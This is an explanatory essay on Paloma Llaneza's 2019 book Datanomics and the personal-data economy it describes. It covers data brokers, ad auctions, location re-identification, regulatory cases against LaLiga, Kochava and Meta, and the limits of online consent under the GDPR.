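# Paloma Llaneza's Datanomics (2019) on how companies collect and use personal data

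## The book, its author and its reception

In *Datanomics*, a book for general readers, the Spanish technology lawyer Paloma Llaneza describes how companies collect and use personal data and what goes wrong as a result. Deusto, an imprint of the Spanish publishing group Planeta, published the 304-page book in Spanish on 19 February 2019. It examines an economy in which many of the best-known services are free to use but earn their companies a great deal of money.

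Booksellers give the book different subtitles. Kobo lists the e-book as *Datanomics* (2020), with a long Spanish subtitle that translates as "All the personal data you give unknowingly and everything companies do with it". Bookish lists the printed book with a milder subtitle, as *Datanomics. Cómo los datos afectan a nuestra vida* (2019), or "How data affect our lives". The longer subtitle is a more useful guide to the book's argument.

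Planeta's press sheet for *Datanomics* (2019) presents the book as one for people who have spent months accepting new privacy policies without reading them, and who post on Instagram and chat on WhatsApp without ever having paid for either. Planeta asks them whether a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, is more dangerous than an unlocked car, why a lender might refuse them credit when they have never missed a payment, and why a police identity check in the street feels intimidating when the location trail on their phone does not. The pitch is a bit breathless (open your eyes before it is too late), but Planeta also promises "data, reports, and confirmed facts", which readers can check.

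Datanomics argues that people give companies their personal data in exchange for free digital services, and that clicking "accept" gives them no real control over how that data is then used. It also argues that the worst harms come more from what companies infer about people than from what people knowingly hand over. Because of such inferences, someone with a clean payment record can be refused a loan.

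The book's argument links three claims of different kinds, and any of them could be false even if the others were true. The claim that data pays for free services is about business models. If consent worked well, it would describe a fairly ordinary bargain, perhaps even a good one. The claim about consent concerns law and human behaviour, and it could be true even if companies only used the data to sell ordinary products. The claim about inference depends on what companies can compute about a person and on who acts on the result. Evidence for it is the hardest to get, since most of the computing happens out of public view.

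### Llaneza's work, and what it does for her argument

Llaneza is a lawyer, systems auditor and security consultant who wrote regularly for the newspaper El País when *Datanomics* was published. Her legal practice centres on the internet and covers network operators, data protection and intellectual property. She has also edited technical standards at ISO, the international standards organisation, and at two European counterparts, CEN and ETSI. Planeta's *Paloma Llaneza*, a short author biography, credits her with more than 25 years of advising businesses. She is chief executive of Razona Legaltech, a consultancy that specialises in digital identity, the ways people prove who they are online.

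Llaneza's work as a systems auditor is good preparation for the book, because an auditor looks at what a company's machines do with data, which can differ from what the company promises in its privacy policy. But her career also gives her a financial interest in the subject. She advises on data protection as a lawyer, and her firm advises on digital identity, so both have more to sell when companies worry about personal data. She also has an interest in not offending businesses, since they are her clients, yet the book is unflattering about them.

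A later comment by Llaneza on age checks shows how close her criticism comes to her consultancy business. She argued that any age verification system must also protect the user's privacy. When she tried to open a direct message on the social network Bluesky, she found that she had to prove her age first, and one option was a credit card. She pointed out that a teenager can always take a parent's card, and that the user has to give the card details to a company whose security may or may not be good. The objection is sensible, and it also describes a problem that clients might well pay a digital identity consultancy to solve. This is not evidence against her claims, but it is a reason to want support for them from people who do not sell a solution.

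Llaneza has continued to take part in public debate. The profile *Paloma Llaneza* at Science Media Centre España, a service that collects expert comment for journalists, includes her comments on the EU's artificial intelligence law, synthetic pornography and Spain's plan to ban children under 16 from social media. These subjects are mostly newer than the book's, and the profile is better evidence of her standing as a commentator than of the book's reception.

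### The terms, and the moment

Most of the vocabulary comes from the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Because the definition includes people who are only identifiable, a record of a phone's movements counts as personal data even if it contains no name, as long as someone can tie it back to the owner.

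Lawyers disagree about what counts as personal data. In *Datos, datos, datos*, Polo Roca (2021) treats metadata (data about a communication, such as its time or place, rather than its content) as non-personal in itself, though a possible threat to privacy. Drawing on rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law are binding, he describes "composite personal data" that is both personal and non-personal. This hybrid category seems unnecessary for some of the data, because the GDPR's definition of personal data already lists location data and online identifiers among the things that can identify a person. Still, he has much the same worry as Llaneza, that records that look harmless individually can be combined into a profile of a person.

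To process personal data, meaning to do more or less anything with it, an organisation needs a legal basis, and the GDPR has six:

- the person's consent;
- a contract with that person;
- a legal obligation;
- the protection of someone's life;
- a task in the public interest;
- the "legitimate interests" of the organisation or a third party, unless the person's own rights outweigh them.

Consent here means a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement. Kobo, the online shop that sells the e-book, asks for it with a banner that visitors can accept or decline. Clicking "Accept All" allows the shop and its partners to collect personal data for several purposes, including personalised content and advertisements on other platforms. Llaneza's argument about consent depends on whether clicking that button amounts to informed agreement. The other five legal bases do not require such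 a click.

Bookish's description of the book distinguishes between data that people provide voluntarily, data they leave behind without knowing it, and data that others infer from both. With a fitness band, another of Planeta's examples, the owner enters a weight and the band records a pulse all night. If a company uses both to estimate that the owner is likely to fall ill, that estimate is inferred data, a fact or prediction about a person that someone has computed and the person never supplied. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as health, solvency or behaviour. A data broker is a company that gathers data on people, usually without dealing with them directly, and sells or licenses it. The Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) enforces the GDPR in Spain.

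The book appeared almost nine months after the GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018. Planeta's line about months of accepting new policies fits this timing, since companies across Europe had sent their users revised terms that spring. The book also came out about a year after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, so the scandal was still fresh in its first readers' minds. Regulators had barely begun to enforce the strict new law. Llaneza could therefore judge it by its text and by how companies first reacted, but not by most of the rulings and fines that would later show what it meant in practice.

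### Reception

The most substantial response on record is a two-page review that Héctor Fouce, of the Complutense University of Madrid, wrote in 2019 for an academic journal of communication. Fouce approaches the book from journalism, beginning with fake news, Donald Trump's election and the Brexit referendum. He complains that people who work in communication can see what is happening to information but still lack the overall view that would explain why. He finds part of the explanation in Llaneza's book.

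Fouce draws some technical history from the book. For decades, engineers designed computer systems to generate no more data than a task required, because processing power was scarce. Once it became cheap, engineers dropped that restraint, and people now give up hundreds of pieces of data without thinking, from phone numbers to sexual preferences. Companies combine these with data on millions of other people to build predictive models. The models are used by the online advertising duopoly of Google and Facebook and also, Fouce adds, for police control and financial forecasting. Users help train the machines whenever they fill in a questionnaire or identify an image. He insists that the processing is not neutral, because the people who program it have prejudices and the social world it learns from is full of them too.

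The other part concerns the companies' power. Their algorithms are trade secrets, and on this account the business depends on outsiders being unable to decipher them. The large platforms' reputation for innovation is partly a myth, because they can buy their competitors and the firms that have new ideas. Competition law does not restrain them, because it treats dominance as a problem only when it affects the price consumers pay, and Google and Facebook charge their users nothing. Fouce calls the belief that users pay nothing the great fallacy of the age, arguing that they pay generously with their data.

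Fouce warmly praises the book, writing that Llaneza is one of the jurists who have worked most on the regulation of new technology in Spain and that her book covers a field that will challenge the old categories of communication research. He does not dispute any of its claims, question its sources or name a case that she might have got wrong. He gives page numbers for five points (the early computers, the advertising duopoly, the training of the systems, the buying of rivals and competition law), so these can safely be attributed to Llaneza. Elsewhere it is often impossible to tell his views from hers.

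At least one of those five points deserved a challenge. The idea that competition law looks only at consumer prices is a fair criticism of a school of thought that long dominated in the United States, but it fits Europe less well. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service in search results, even though users don't pay to search. Fouce's own position also hardens without new evidence. Near the start he grants that the political role of fake news is still under discussion, but by the end he holds that, after Cambridge Analytica, we know for certain that a few digital companies threaten our democracies.

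Fouce's review mentions neither the GDPR, which was new at the time, nor consent, which is odd given that Llaneza is a data protection lawyer. His one example of regulation moving in the right direction is the EU's new copyright rules. He endorses the claim that people exchange their data for free services and touches on prediction, but passes over the part of the argument where her legal training matters most. Fouce, a scholar of communication, reads the book sympathetically and does not test her legal claims or her evidence.

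Press reception is harder to trace. A search for interviews and reviews from 2019 and 2020 in El País, El Confidencial, La Vanguardia, elDiario.es, ABC, RTVE and BBC Mundo found none. Newspaper archives are patchy and radio interviews leave little record, so this is weak evidence that nobody interviewed Llaneza, but it means there is no record to consult of a journalist pressing her on a weak point. *Datanomics* does appear beside Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* on a reading list from Fundación Telefónica, *Para saber más: viviendo en las nubes*. The foundation belongs to Spain's largest phone company, and phone data is one of the book's subjects. An academic review and a place on a reading list do not show that the book had wide influence or shaped the Spanish debate.

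### Beside Zuboff and Véliz

Two better-known books discuss many of the same issues. Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, published *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* in English in January 2019, a month before *Datanomics*, so it is unlikely that either book was a response to the other. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Privacy Is Power* in 2020.

Zuboff argues that companies such as Google developed a new kind of capitalism after finding that they collected more data on behaviour than they needed to run their services. They turned the surplus into predictions, sold those to advertisers and other businesses, and then learned that the surest way to predict behaviour is to steer it. Spanish-speaking scholars also took up the idea. Estévez Araujo (2022), in *La algoritmización en el mundo del capitalismo de la vigilancia*, describes companies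 that use statistical correlations to predict and manipulate conduct, and adds the state as a partner in a surveillance "complex". Zuboff's theory goes further than the slogan in Planeta's publicity, that if the product is free then perhaps you are the product. She sees people as closer to the raw material and the prediction as the product. She calls for new rights, new laws aimed at the trade in predictions itself, and collective resistance, and doubts that existing privacy and competition law is enough.

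Véliz starts from the value of privacy. In the Spanish edition, as excerpted in El Boomeran's *Privacidad es poder* (2022), she describes privacy as keeping certain intimate things to oneself, such as thoughts, conversations and plans, and holds that people need it to rest from the company of others and to explore new ideas. Turégano (2021), in *Comentario a Carissa Véliz, Privacy is power*, notes that the book has no chapter on what privacy is or why it matters, so readers must piece the concept together from remarks like these. The political argument is more developed. Data about one person also reveals things about others, so privacy is a collective matter, and whoever holds the data has power over everyone it describes. This raises a different problem with consent from the one Llaneza describes, since even a user who read every policy carefully could not agree on behalf of relatives and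 friends.

Véliz is also the most specific of the three about what to do. She wants governments to ban personalised advertising and end the trade in personal data, and she gives readers steps they can take themselves. According to Turégano, Véliz sees the present as a historic chance to build an economy compatible with privacy, now that people know more about how companies exploit their data and the law regulates the practice more closely.

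Llaneza's remedies are harder to identify. Planeta sells the book as an eye-opener and promises no programme of reform. Fouce closes by demanding that the platforms answer for what they do and redistribute what they earn, but this seems to be his own view rather than hers. Her contribution is in concrete examples: the robot vacuum cleaner, the fitness band and the refused loan. This makes *Datanomics* the least ambitious of the three as theory, but also easier to test, because such examples involve particular devices, companies and decisions, and someone can check what happens to the data.

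## How free services, phones and data brokers collect and trade data

The restraint that Llaneza sees in early computing, as Fouce reports it, came from cost. Engineers had never meant it to protect anyone, so nobody defended it once processing became cheap and data profitable. European law now requires something similar, called data minimisation, which limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose.

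Only some of the examples on Planeta's press sheet involve free services. Instagram is free to use, and its owner, now called Meta, earned more than 98 per cent of its 2018 revenue from advertising. People buy the Roomba and the activity bracelet, and the maker gets their data as well as their money. *Wearable devices and the law* (2026), an article by the Spanish law firm ECIJA, lists heart rate, sleep, location and exercise among the things wearables record. The phone's location trail involves both paid and free products, since the owner pays for the phone and the connection and then installs free apps that read its position.

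Whether people "pay" with data was an open legal question while Llaneza was writing. Martínez Velencoso and Sancho López (2018), in *El nuevo concepto de onerosidad en el mercado digital*, discuss a European Commission proposal that treated personal data as something a consumer could give in return for digital content. The aim was to help consumers, since someone who has paid for a defective product can demand a remedy, while someone who received it as a gift has little claim. But the EU's data protection supervisor objected in 2017 that nobody should have to hand over data as payment for an online service. The proposal also covered only data that the consumer actively supplied, which left out data collected by cookies, even those the user had accepted, and would have excluded much of the collection that worries Llaneza. The final directive, which the EU adopted three months after *Datanomics*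 appeared, kept the remedies but dropped the language of payment.

The metaphor is also weak because people normally know a price when they pay it. Invertia's *Te limpian la casa gratis* (2026) describes a company that cleans flats in Manhattan for free to collect data, and compares such firms to the internet companies of the late 1990s, which quickly spent their capital on things they hoped to make money from later. Neither the company nor its customers know what the data is worth.

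### One free app, step by step

Suppose someone installs a free weather app. The app is invented, but every step in the table is common practice.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who pays | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | A tap on "allow" | The phone's position, for as long as access lasts | Nobody | A prompt that names the app, and sometimes a location icon |
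| Embedded code, written by another company | Position, time, phone model | A copy on that company's servers | Often the other company, in cash or free tools for the developer | Perhaps a line in the privacy policy |
| Advertising identifier | A code that the phone's operating system assigns | A label for joining records from different apps | Nobody | A setting to reset the code or turn it off |
| Real-time bidding | The identifier, the app's name, often a location | One advertisement, and a copy of the data for each bidder | The winning advertiser; the developer and the intermediaries share the money | The advertisement |
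| Data broker | Records from embedded code, auctions and other brokers | Movement histories and lists of people to target | The broker pays its suppliers | Nothing, unless the user knows which broker to ask |
| Buyer | The broker's file, or a tool for searching it | An advertising campaign, a market study, an investigation | The buyer pays the broker | Usually nothing |

The advertising identifier contains no name, but if a weather app and a dating app on the same phone both report it, anyone who obtains both records can combine them. Users have more control over the identifier now than when the book came out. Since 2021 Apple has withheld it from an app unless the user agrees to tracking, and Google lets Android users delete theirs.

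Real-time bidding is an automated auction that takes place while a page or app loads. The app sends a description of the user and the available ad space to an exchange, which passes it to companies that bid on behalf of advertisers. Each company has about a tenth of a second to compare the description with its own records and offer a price. The exchange accepts the best offer, and the winner's advertisement appears. All the bidders receive the user's data, including those that lose and pay nothing.

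Exchanges commonly forbid bidders to keep that data for other purposes, but outsiders can't easily check whether bidders comply. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the broker Mobilewalla of breaking this rule. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla gathered more than 500 million advertising identifiers with precise locations between January 2018 and June 2020, partly from auctions it had not won. The case strongly supports Llaneza's general picture, because it shows data leaving the advertising system while the user sees only an advert.

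Some brokers collect data directly from people. Llorca-Abad and Cano-Orón's *How Social Networks and Data Brokers trade with Private Data* describes the methods of an unnamed European broker with a turnover of more than 12 million euros a year, based on a 2015 interview with one of its managers. An advertisement offers a prize. The player enters a name, age and gender, then an email and postal address. After accepting the legal terms, the player also gives a mobile operator, car insurer, profession and some hobbies. The company sells the record until the contact details stop working, which the manager said meant keeping it "virtually forever". The interview predates the GDPR, so it does not show what such a company may lawfully do in Europe today.

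Brokered data can also be used outside advertising. Planeta contrasts police identity checks with the location trail a phone leaves, but the police may be able to buy that trail. *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that advocates have asked the state to investigate brokers they accuse of breaking its law by selling data to police and federal immigration agencies. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) also mentions foreign actors and developers of generative AI models as possible recipients of brokered data.

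### Why a trail without a name identifies someone

Location files can reveal who owns a phone, even though brokers often describe the files as anonymous because they contain codes instead of names. A phone that is at one address at night and at another during working hours very probably belongs to the one person who lives at the first and works at the second. Anyone with a staff list and an address book can find that person's name.

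In the 2013 study *Unique in the Crowd*, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, then at MIT, and three colleagues measured how distinctive such trails are. They obtained fifteen months of records on 1.5 million customers of a mobile operator in a small European country. Each record gave the hour of a call or text and the antenna that handled it, so it showed only roughly which neighbourhood the phone was in. The researchers picked a few points at random from one person's trail and checked whether anyone else's trail contained all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95 per cent of people, and two singled out more than half.

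They then blurred the data by merging neighbouring antennas and lengthening the time windows, but this reduced uniqueness surprisingly little. Uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would still be about four fifths as unique.

A unique trail does not yet have a name attached. To identify its owner, someone must know from another source where that person was on four occasions, though a few dated photographs or a work diary would be enough. Also, 1.5 million people is a small population compared with a large broker's file, and a bigger crowd contains more people with similar habits. But apps can record a position to within metres, which is far more precise than an antenna's coverage area. I expect the precision to matter more, given how little the blurring achieved.

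Data can reveal sensitive information even if nobody identifies the person it came from. ECIJA recounts how a workout uploaded to the sports app Strava revealed the position of the French aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*.

### The football app and the vacuum cleaner

Less than four months after *Datanomics* came out, the AEPD fined LaLiga, Spain's professional football league, 250,000 euros over its official app. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1263/2024* (2024) describes how the app worked. LaLiga wanted to catch bars that showed matches without paying for them. Users could tick a box to let LaLiga use their phone's microphone and location for this purpose. During matches, the app picked up fragments of sound and the phone converted each into a code, or "fingerprint", which LaLiga said nobody could reverse. If the code matched the broadcast, LaLiga knew the phone was near a screen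 showing the game, and the location indicated which bar. The app had more than 10 million users, according to Linklaters' *La Liga fined for using phone microphones in anti piracy initiative*.

The AEPD objected to the lack of transparency and thought the phone should have displayed an icon each time the microphone came on. LaLiga called the penalty unjust and said the agency had not tried to understand the technology (Martin, 2019). The Audiencia Nacional, a national court in Madrid, upheld the fine in October 2021.

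The Supreme Court annulled the AEPD's fine against LaLiga in July 2024. It agreed that users forget what they accepted months ago, that a warning at each activation was proportionate and that the AEPD could require one. But no rule had mentioned such a warning when LaLiga launched the function, and LaLiga had given users all the information the GDPR lists. The court said the AEPD should have ordered the change first and punished LaLiga only if it refused.

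A reader of *Datanomics* could fairly cite the LaLiga case as proof that a football scores app may turn a phone into a listening device for someone else's purposes. It is poor evidence of a trade in data, because LaLiga was targeting bar owners to protect its broadcasting income. The case also doesn't support the popular belief that phones eavesdrop on conversations to choose advertisements. Cox Media Group did offer advertisers an "active listening" service of that kind, but in August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring it and two other firms to pay $930,000. The firms had allegedly deceived their customers by selling a service that did not exist as they described it.

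iRobot, which makes the Roomba, also could have sold its customers' data but had not. In July 2017 its head, Colin Angle, hinted that the company might sell the maps its robots make of people's homes. Within days, according to RTInsights, iRobot said it had no plans to sell data but might share it with other firms. By then a Belgian newspaper had already run a headline wrongly saying that the robot sells your floor plan to Google. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Media contributions* (2017) records the headline because one of the university's researchers gave the paper an interview.

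In December 2022 MIT Technology Review's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet* revealed that intimate pictures taken by robot vacuums had reached social media. iRobot had collected them in 2020 with special test versions of its robots and sent them to a contractor, Scale AI, whose workers labelled objects in the images so that the robots could learn to recognise furniture and pets. Some workers in Venezuela posted pictures in online groups. As iRobot correctly pointed out, ordinary customers' robots were not involved. The test households had agreed to be recorded, but several later said they had not expected strangers to look at the pictures. Planeta's comparison of a Roomba with an unlocked car is moderately apt if the worry is about who handles the data afterwards.

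### The location brokers

The evidence is much stronger for brokers. The longest of the FTC's cases concerned Kochava, an Idaho company that gathers consumer data from mobile devices. Bloomberg Law's *Kochava Inc. Settles Location Data Trade Practice Suit With FTC* (2026) lists location, gender, age, ethnicity, income and political affiliation among the data it sold. The FTC also alleged that Kochava linked precise locations to names, home addresses and phone numbers, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026). If so, its customers could identify people without the re-identification that de Montjoye and his colleagues had shown to be possible.

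The FTC sued Kochava in 2022, and the parties filed a settlement in May 2026. Kochava and its subsidiary neither admitted nor denied the allegations (Willkie, 2026). They may no longer sell data tied to sensitive places, such as clinics and places of worship, unless the person expressly agrees and the data is used to provide something that person asked for. They must also check their suppliers (Proskauer, *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat*, 2026). They may still sell data about other places, and the order expires after ten years.

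In January 2025 a hacker published a sample of files from another location broker, Gravy Analytics, which the FTC had accused a month earlier of selling sensitive location data without valid consent. The sample contained tens of millions of location points and listed thousands of apps, including Candy Crush and Tinder. Several developers told journalists that they had never dealt with Gravy. That may well be true, because much of the data seems to have come from advertising auctions, where developers know no more than users about who is collecting it. I find this the most telling of the later cases because it shows the whole chain, and shows that data can leak even from a company whose business depends on controlling it.

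The California Privacy Protection Agency's *SalesIntel Research Inc Decision and Final Stipulated Order* (2026), dated 27 August, is one of the state's most recent broker decisions. It fined a Virginia company for failing to register as a broker on time. The company offers more than 200 million professional contacts, 54 million mobile numbers and guesses about who is changing jobs. The fine was 36,400 dollars, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. That equals 182 days at the 200 dollars a day that Californian law sets for registration offences.

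Registration matters because people cannot ask a company to delete their data if they have never heard of it. California now runs a single platform that sends deletion requests to all registered brokers, but unregistered brokers don't receive them. In *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted more than 750 brokers across five state registries in 2025 and found many that were listed in one state but not in another. Appel (2026) reported in *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers* that the agency proposed in November 2026 to make brokers hire outside auditors.

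### Who sells data and who sells an audience

Planeta's slogan about the user being the product blurs the difference between two businesses. Kochava, Gravy Analytics and SalesIntel sell data, and their customers receive records or a way to search them. Meta and Google mostly sell access to an audience. If a shoe company asks Instagram to show its advertisement to runners in Seville, Meta does so without telling the company who they are. Meta has good reason to keep the data to itself, because an advertiser with a copy would need Meta less. In *La economía invisible de la atención* (2025), Mar España, a former head of the AEPD, puts attention at the centre of the trade and describes designs, such as endless scrolling, that hold people's attention for as long as possible.

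The distinction is not always clear. Google also runs advertising exchanges, which send data about users to outside bidders. Facebook once let app developers collect information about their users' friends, which is how Cambridge Analytica got its data. Facebook did not charge for this access, which it offered to attract developers. A company can also misuse data without selling any. In September 2026, Ireland's regulator fined Google over its handling of location data and gave it six months to comply with the GDPR, according to MediaPost's *Google Fined By Irish Privacy Regulator For Location Data* (2026).

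Selling data carries different risks from selling access. A buyer can copy a broker's file, resell it or lose it to a hacker, and nobody can take it back. When a platform sells only access, the data stays in one place, and the main worry is how much power the platform has.

A paid service can earn money from both fees and personal data, although the slogan implies that paying would solve the problem. AT&T and Verizon charge their customers every month and also sold access to their locations. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court backed the fines for this by eight votes to one, according to Bode, Cushing and Masnick. Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* reports that FedEx, also a paid service, agreed to pay nearly 3 million dollars to settle claims that it shared website visitors' data with advertisers without telling them.

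### Competition law and free services

Like the European Commission's 2017 fine on Google, a German decision is evidence against Llaneza's claim that competition law considers only consumer prices. In the month the book appeared, Germany's competition authority ruled, on grounds other than price, that Facebook had abused its dominance by combining data from its own services and other websites without users' voluntary consent.

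Two American rulings have since weakened the claim. In August 2024 the federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, even though searching is free. It had done so largely by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default, and it spent more than 26 billion dollars on such deals in 2021. Mehta's evidence included an internal Google study from 2020, which indicated that the company could make its search results considerably worse without losing revenue. In April 2025 another federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, found that Google had illegally monopolised two parts of online advertising, the software that publishers use to sell space and the exchange that runs the auctions.

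Llaneza's point holds in a weaker form. Both judges considered prices, but only those that advertisers and publishers paid. Mehta found that Google could raise the price of text advertisements without fear of competitors, and Brinkema pointed to the 20 per cent fee that Google had maintained on its exchange for years. Neither court treated the collection of personal data as the harm in itself. One of Mehta's remedies even appears to work against privacy. He ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals, so more competitors will hold information about what people search for, though the order requires safeguards.

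The EU's Digital Markets Act, whose main duties have applied since March 2024, regulates very large platforms without requiring the European Commission to prove that anyone paid too much. The Commission designates these platforms as "gatekeepers", mainly by their turnover or market value and their number of users. Among other duties, a gatekeeper must not combine personal data from its separate services unless the user consents. By 2024 the Commission had designated seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Apple. A broker the size of Kochava or Gravy Analytics falls far below the thresholds.

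## Why Llaneza says consent does not protect people

Much of the data that brokers and advertisers trade is collected after someone taps "allow" or "accept". Llaneza thinks the tap is weak evidence of consent, mainly because people don't read what they accept. In later writing, she adds that users can't foresee what will happen to their data and that the alternatives are often no better.

Llaneza explained most fully that people don't read privacy policies a year after the book, when she entered a set of privacy icons for an AEPD prize. In her application, *Memoria descriptiva de la iniciativa Consent Commons* (Llaneza, 2020), she recalls asking colleagues, lecture audiences and people on the metro whether they had one of the meters that measure television ratings, and nobody ever did. People who have opened, read and understood a privacy policy seem to her about as rare. She cites an experiment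 at Berkeley in which no participant clicked on the link to the policy.

Llaneza blames the documents, which lawyers write for other lawyers and which mainly protect the company. She warns against concluding that people don't care. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer federation, cites a YouGov poll that supports her. Only 11 per cent of respondents in France and Germany were happy for companies to use their personal data for personalised advertising.

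To take an invented example, someone who uses 100 services, each with a 4,000-word policy, would need about 28 hours to read all the policies at 240 words a minute. They would have more to read whenever a company changed its terms.

Llaneza relies on a 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor that the average privacy policy took ten minutes to read and the average American visited 1,462 websites a year. She says reading all the policies would take 25 full days, or 76 eight-hour working days, a year. But 1,462 policies at ten minutes each take 244 hours, or about 30 working days. Her total for the whole country, 53.8 million hours, is too low. It comes to about a quarter of an hour per internet user, so she must mean billions. The corrected figures still support her argument, since nobody spends 30 working days a year reading privacy policies.

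Even someone who reads the terms carefully would struggle to learn how their data will be used later. Suárez-Gonzalo (2017), in *Big social data*, explains that companies doing large-scale data analysis collect data first and look for patterns afterwards. Such a company can't fully describe the results in advance, and some will be inferred data that nobody agreed to supply. She also describes most online consent as "take it or leave it". De Barrón Arniches (2019), in *La pérdida de privacidad en la contratación electrónica*, likewise treats the user as the weaker party to a standard contract they cannot negotiate. For example, if a child's class organises everything on WhatsApp, a parent who refuses its terms will miss the messages.

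Llaneza proposes a modest remedy that would keep consent but add free icons, called Consent Commons. The icons show at a glance why a company wants data, which legal basis it relies on, whether it passes the data on and where it stores it. Part of her case for them is weak, including the popular but unsupported claim that people process images 60,000 times faster than text. Telefónica put the icons on a service with about 150,000 visits a month and counted 5,200 clicks on them in the first month, or roughly one for every 29 visits. People can learn something from an icon without clicking, so the figure doesn't show whether the icons work. Even a perfect icon would only inform the parent who uses WhatsApp, not provide an alternative to it.

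### What the GDPR requires of a click

The GDPR already deals with much of this on paper. Article 4 defines consent, and Article 6 lists it as one of six legal bases for processing personal data. Article 7 requires companies to be able to prove that the person agreed, to word the request plainly and keep it separate from other matters, and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

The hardest requirement for consent to meet is that it be "freely given." In *El consentimiento del interesado*, Landa Reza (2021) tests this by asking whether one side is much more powerful than the other and whether the company makes the service conditional on data it doesn't need. She also asks whether the person can agree to one purpose and refuse another, and whether they can refuse, or change their mind later, without being worse off for it. In her example, an exercise app needs the phone's location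 to measure a run, but if it won't install without access to the microphone too, the user's consent to microphone access is not freely given.

Many everyday clicks would fail these tests, so Llaneza's complaint is partly that companies don't follow the law. Her point about reading goes further, because a company can offer a fair choice and write a clear notice that nobody reads. *Consentir sin entender* (2026), a paper from APEPIA, a Spanish association of privacy professionals, raises similar doubts and describes privacy lawyers as largely translators of a language nobody understands.

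### Experiments with consent banners

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the cookie notice on a German website and recorded what more than 80,000 visitors did. Moving the notice to the lower left made people more likely to respond to it. Highlighting the "accept" button or ticking boxes in advance made them more likely to agree. The researchers estimated that if sites left everything off by default and asked about each purpose separately, fewer than one visitor in a thousand would allow third-party cookies.

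A year later, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined 680 popular British websites that used the five leading suppliers of consent pop-ups. Only 11.8 per cent met three minimal conditions: they ticked no boxes in advance, made refusing as easy as accepting, and did not treat browsing as agreement. The team then tested different designs on 40 people and found that removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the effect was large and fits the German results.

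In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied the cookie banners that people saw as they browsed. When the design didn't push them either way, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. This is far more than the German estimate of one in a thousand, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the German estimate assumed a separate decision for each purpose and counted visitors who ignored the notice. If layout can change the result this much, it's hard to treat either figure as what people really want.

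Many people in the 2025 experiment closed the banner, and a survey showed that they were confused about what closing it did. The economists calculated that users would gain far more from setting a preference once in the browser than from any improvement to the banners, mainly because it would save them time.

### What the courts have said about the boxes

In October 2019, the CJEU ruled on a case involving Planet49, a German company that had pre-ticked the box for advertising cookies on its online prize draw. The court held that users must do something to agree, so leaving the box ticked is not consent. It also held that the site had to say how long the cookies would last and whether other companies could read them. The court did not decide whether consent is freely given when a company requires it to enter a draw, because the German judges had not asked.

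A later case concerned the Transparency and Consent Framework, which turns a user's answer to a consent banner into a string of characters and passes it to the companies in real-time bidding. IAB Europe, an advertising industry association, runs the framework. Belgium's data protection authority found in 2022 that it broke the GDPR and fined the association 250,000 euros. The CJEU held in March 2024 that the string can be personal data and that IAB Europe can share responsibility for it. In May 2025 a Brussels court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds but reached the same main conclusions and kept the fine. The court did not hold IAB Europe responsible for what advertisers do with the data afterwards.

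The Belgian case may matter more to Llaneza's argument than the Planet49 case. Planet49 used a pre-ticked consent box, which is easy to replace. IAB Europe's framework, the subject of the Belgian case, recorded users' consent choices for a large part of the advertising industry, and years of litigation changed its rules without ending its use.

### Meta's search for a legal basis

Meta has tried several ways to justify using people's data for personalised advertising in Europe.

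| From | What Meta relied on | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | A contract: personalised advertising was part of the service | Ireland's regulator fined Meta 390 million euros in January 2023 |
| April 2023 | Its legitimate interests, with a right for users to object | The CJEU rejected the argument in July 2023 |
| November 2023 | Pay or consent: accept tracking, or pay from 9.99 euros a month | The European Commission fined Meta 200 million euros in April 2025 |
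| November 2024 | The same choice at a lower price, plus a free version with "less personalised" advertising | Meta promised the Commission a revised choice from January 2026 |

The contract argument lasted longest. The campaign group noyb complained about it on the day the GDPR began to apply. Ireland's regulator was willing to accept the argument, but the other European authorities overruled the regulator, and the fine came more than four and a half years after the complaint.

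The CJEU's judgment of July 2023 arose from the German competition ruling against Facebook. The court held that a company can rely on a contract only for processing that the service could not do without, and that people can use a social network without personalised advertising. It also held that Meta's wish to fund a free service did not outweigh its users' rights, since they would not reasonably expect so much tracking without being asked. That left consent as the legal basis for personalised advertising. The court added that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but that its dominance counts against it when judges decide whether users were free to refuse. Users who refuse must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

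Meta based its subscription on those last words. Within weeks, consumer groups complained that Meta had partly blocked people from its services to force a quick decision, according to Fortune (2023). If all 100 services in the reading example also charged 9.99 euros a month, refusing consent to all of them would cost nearly 12,000 euros a year.

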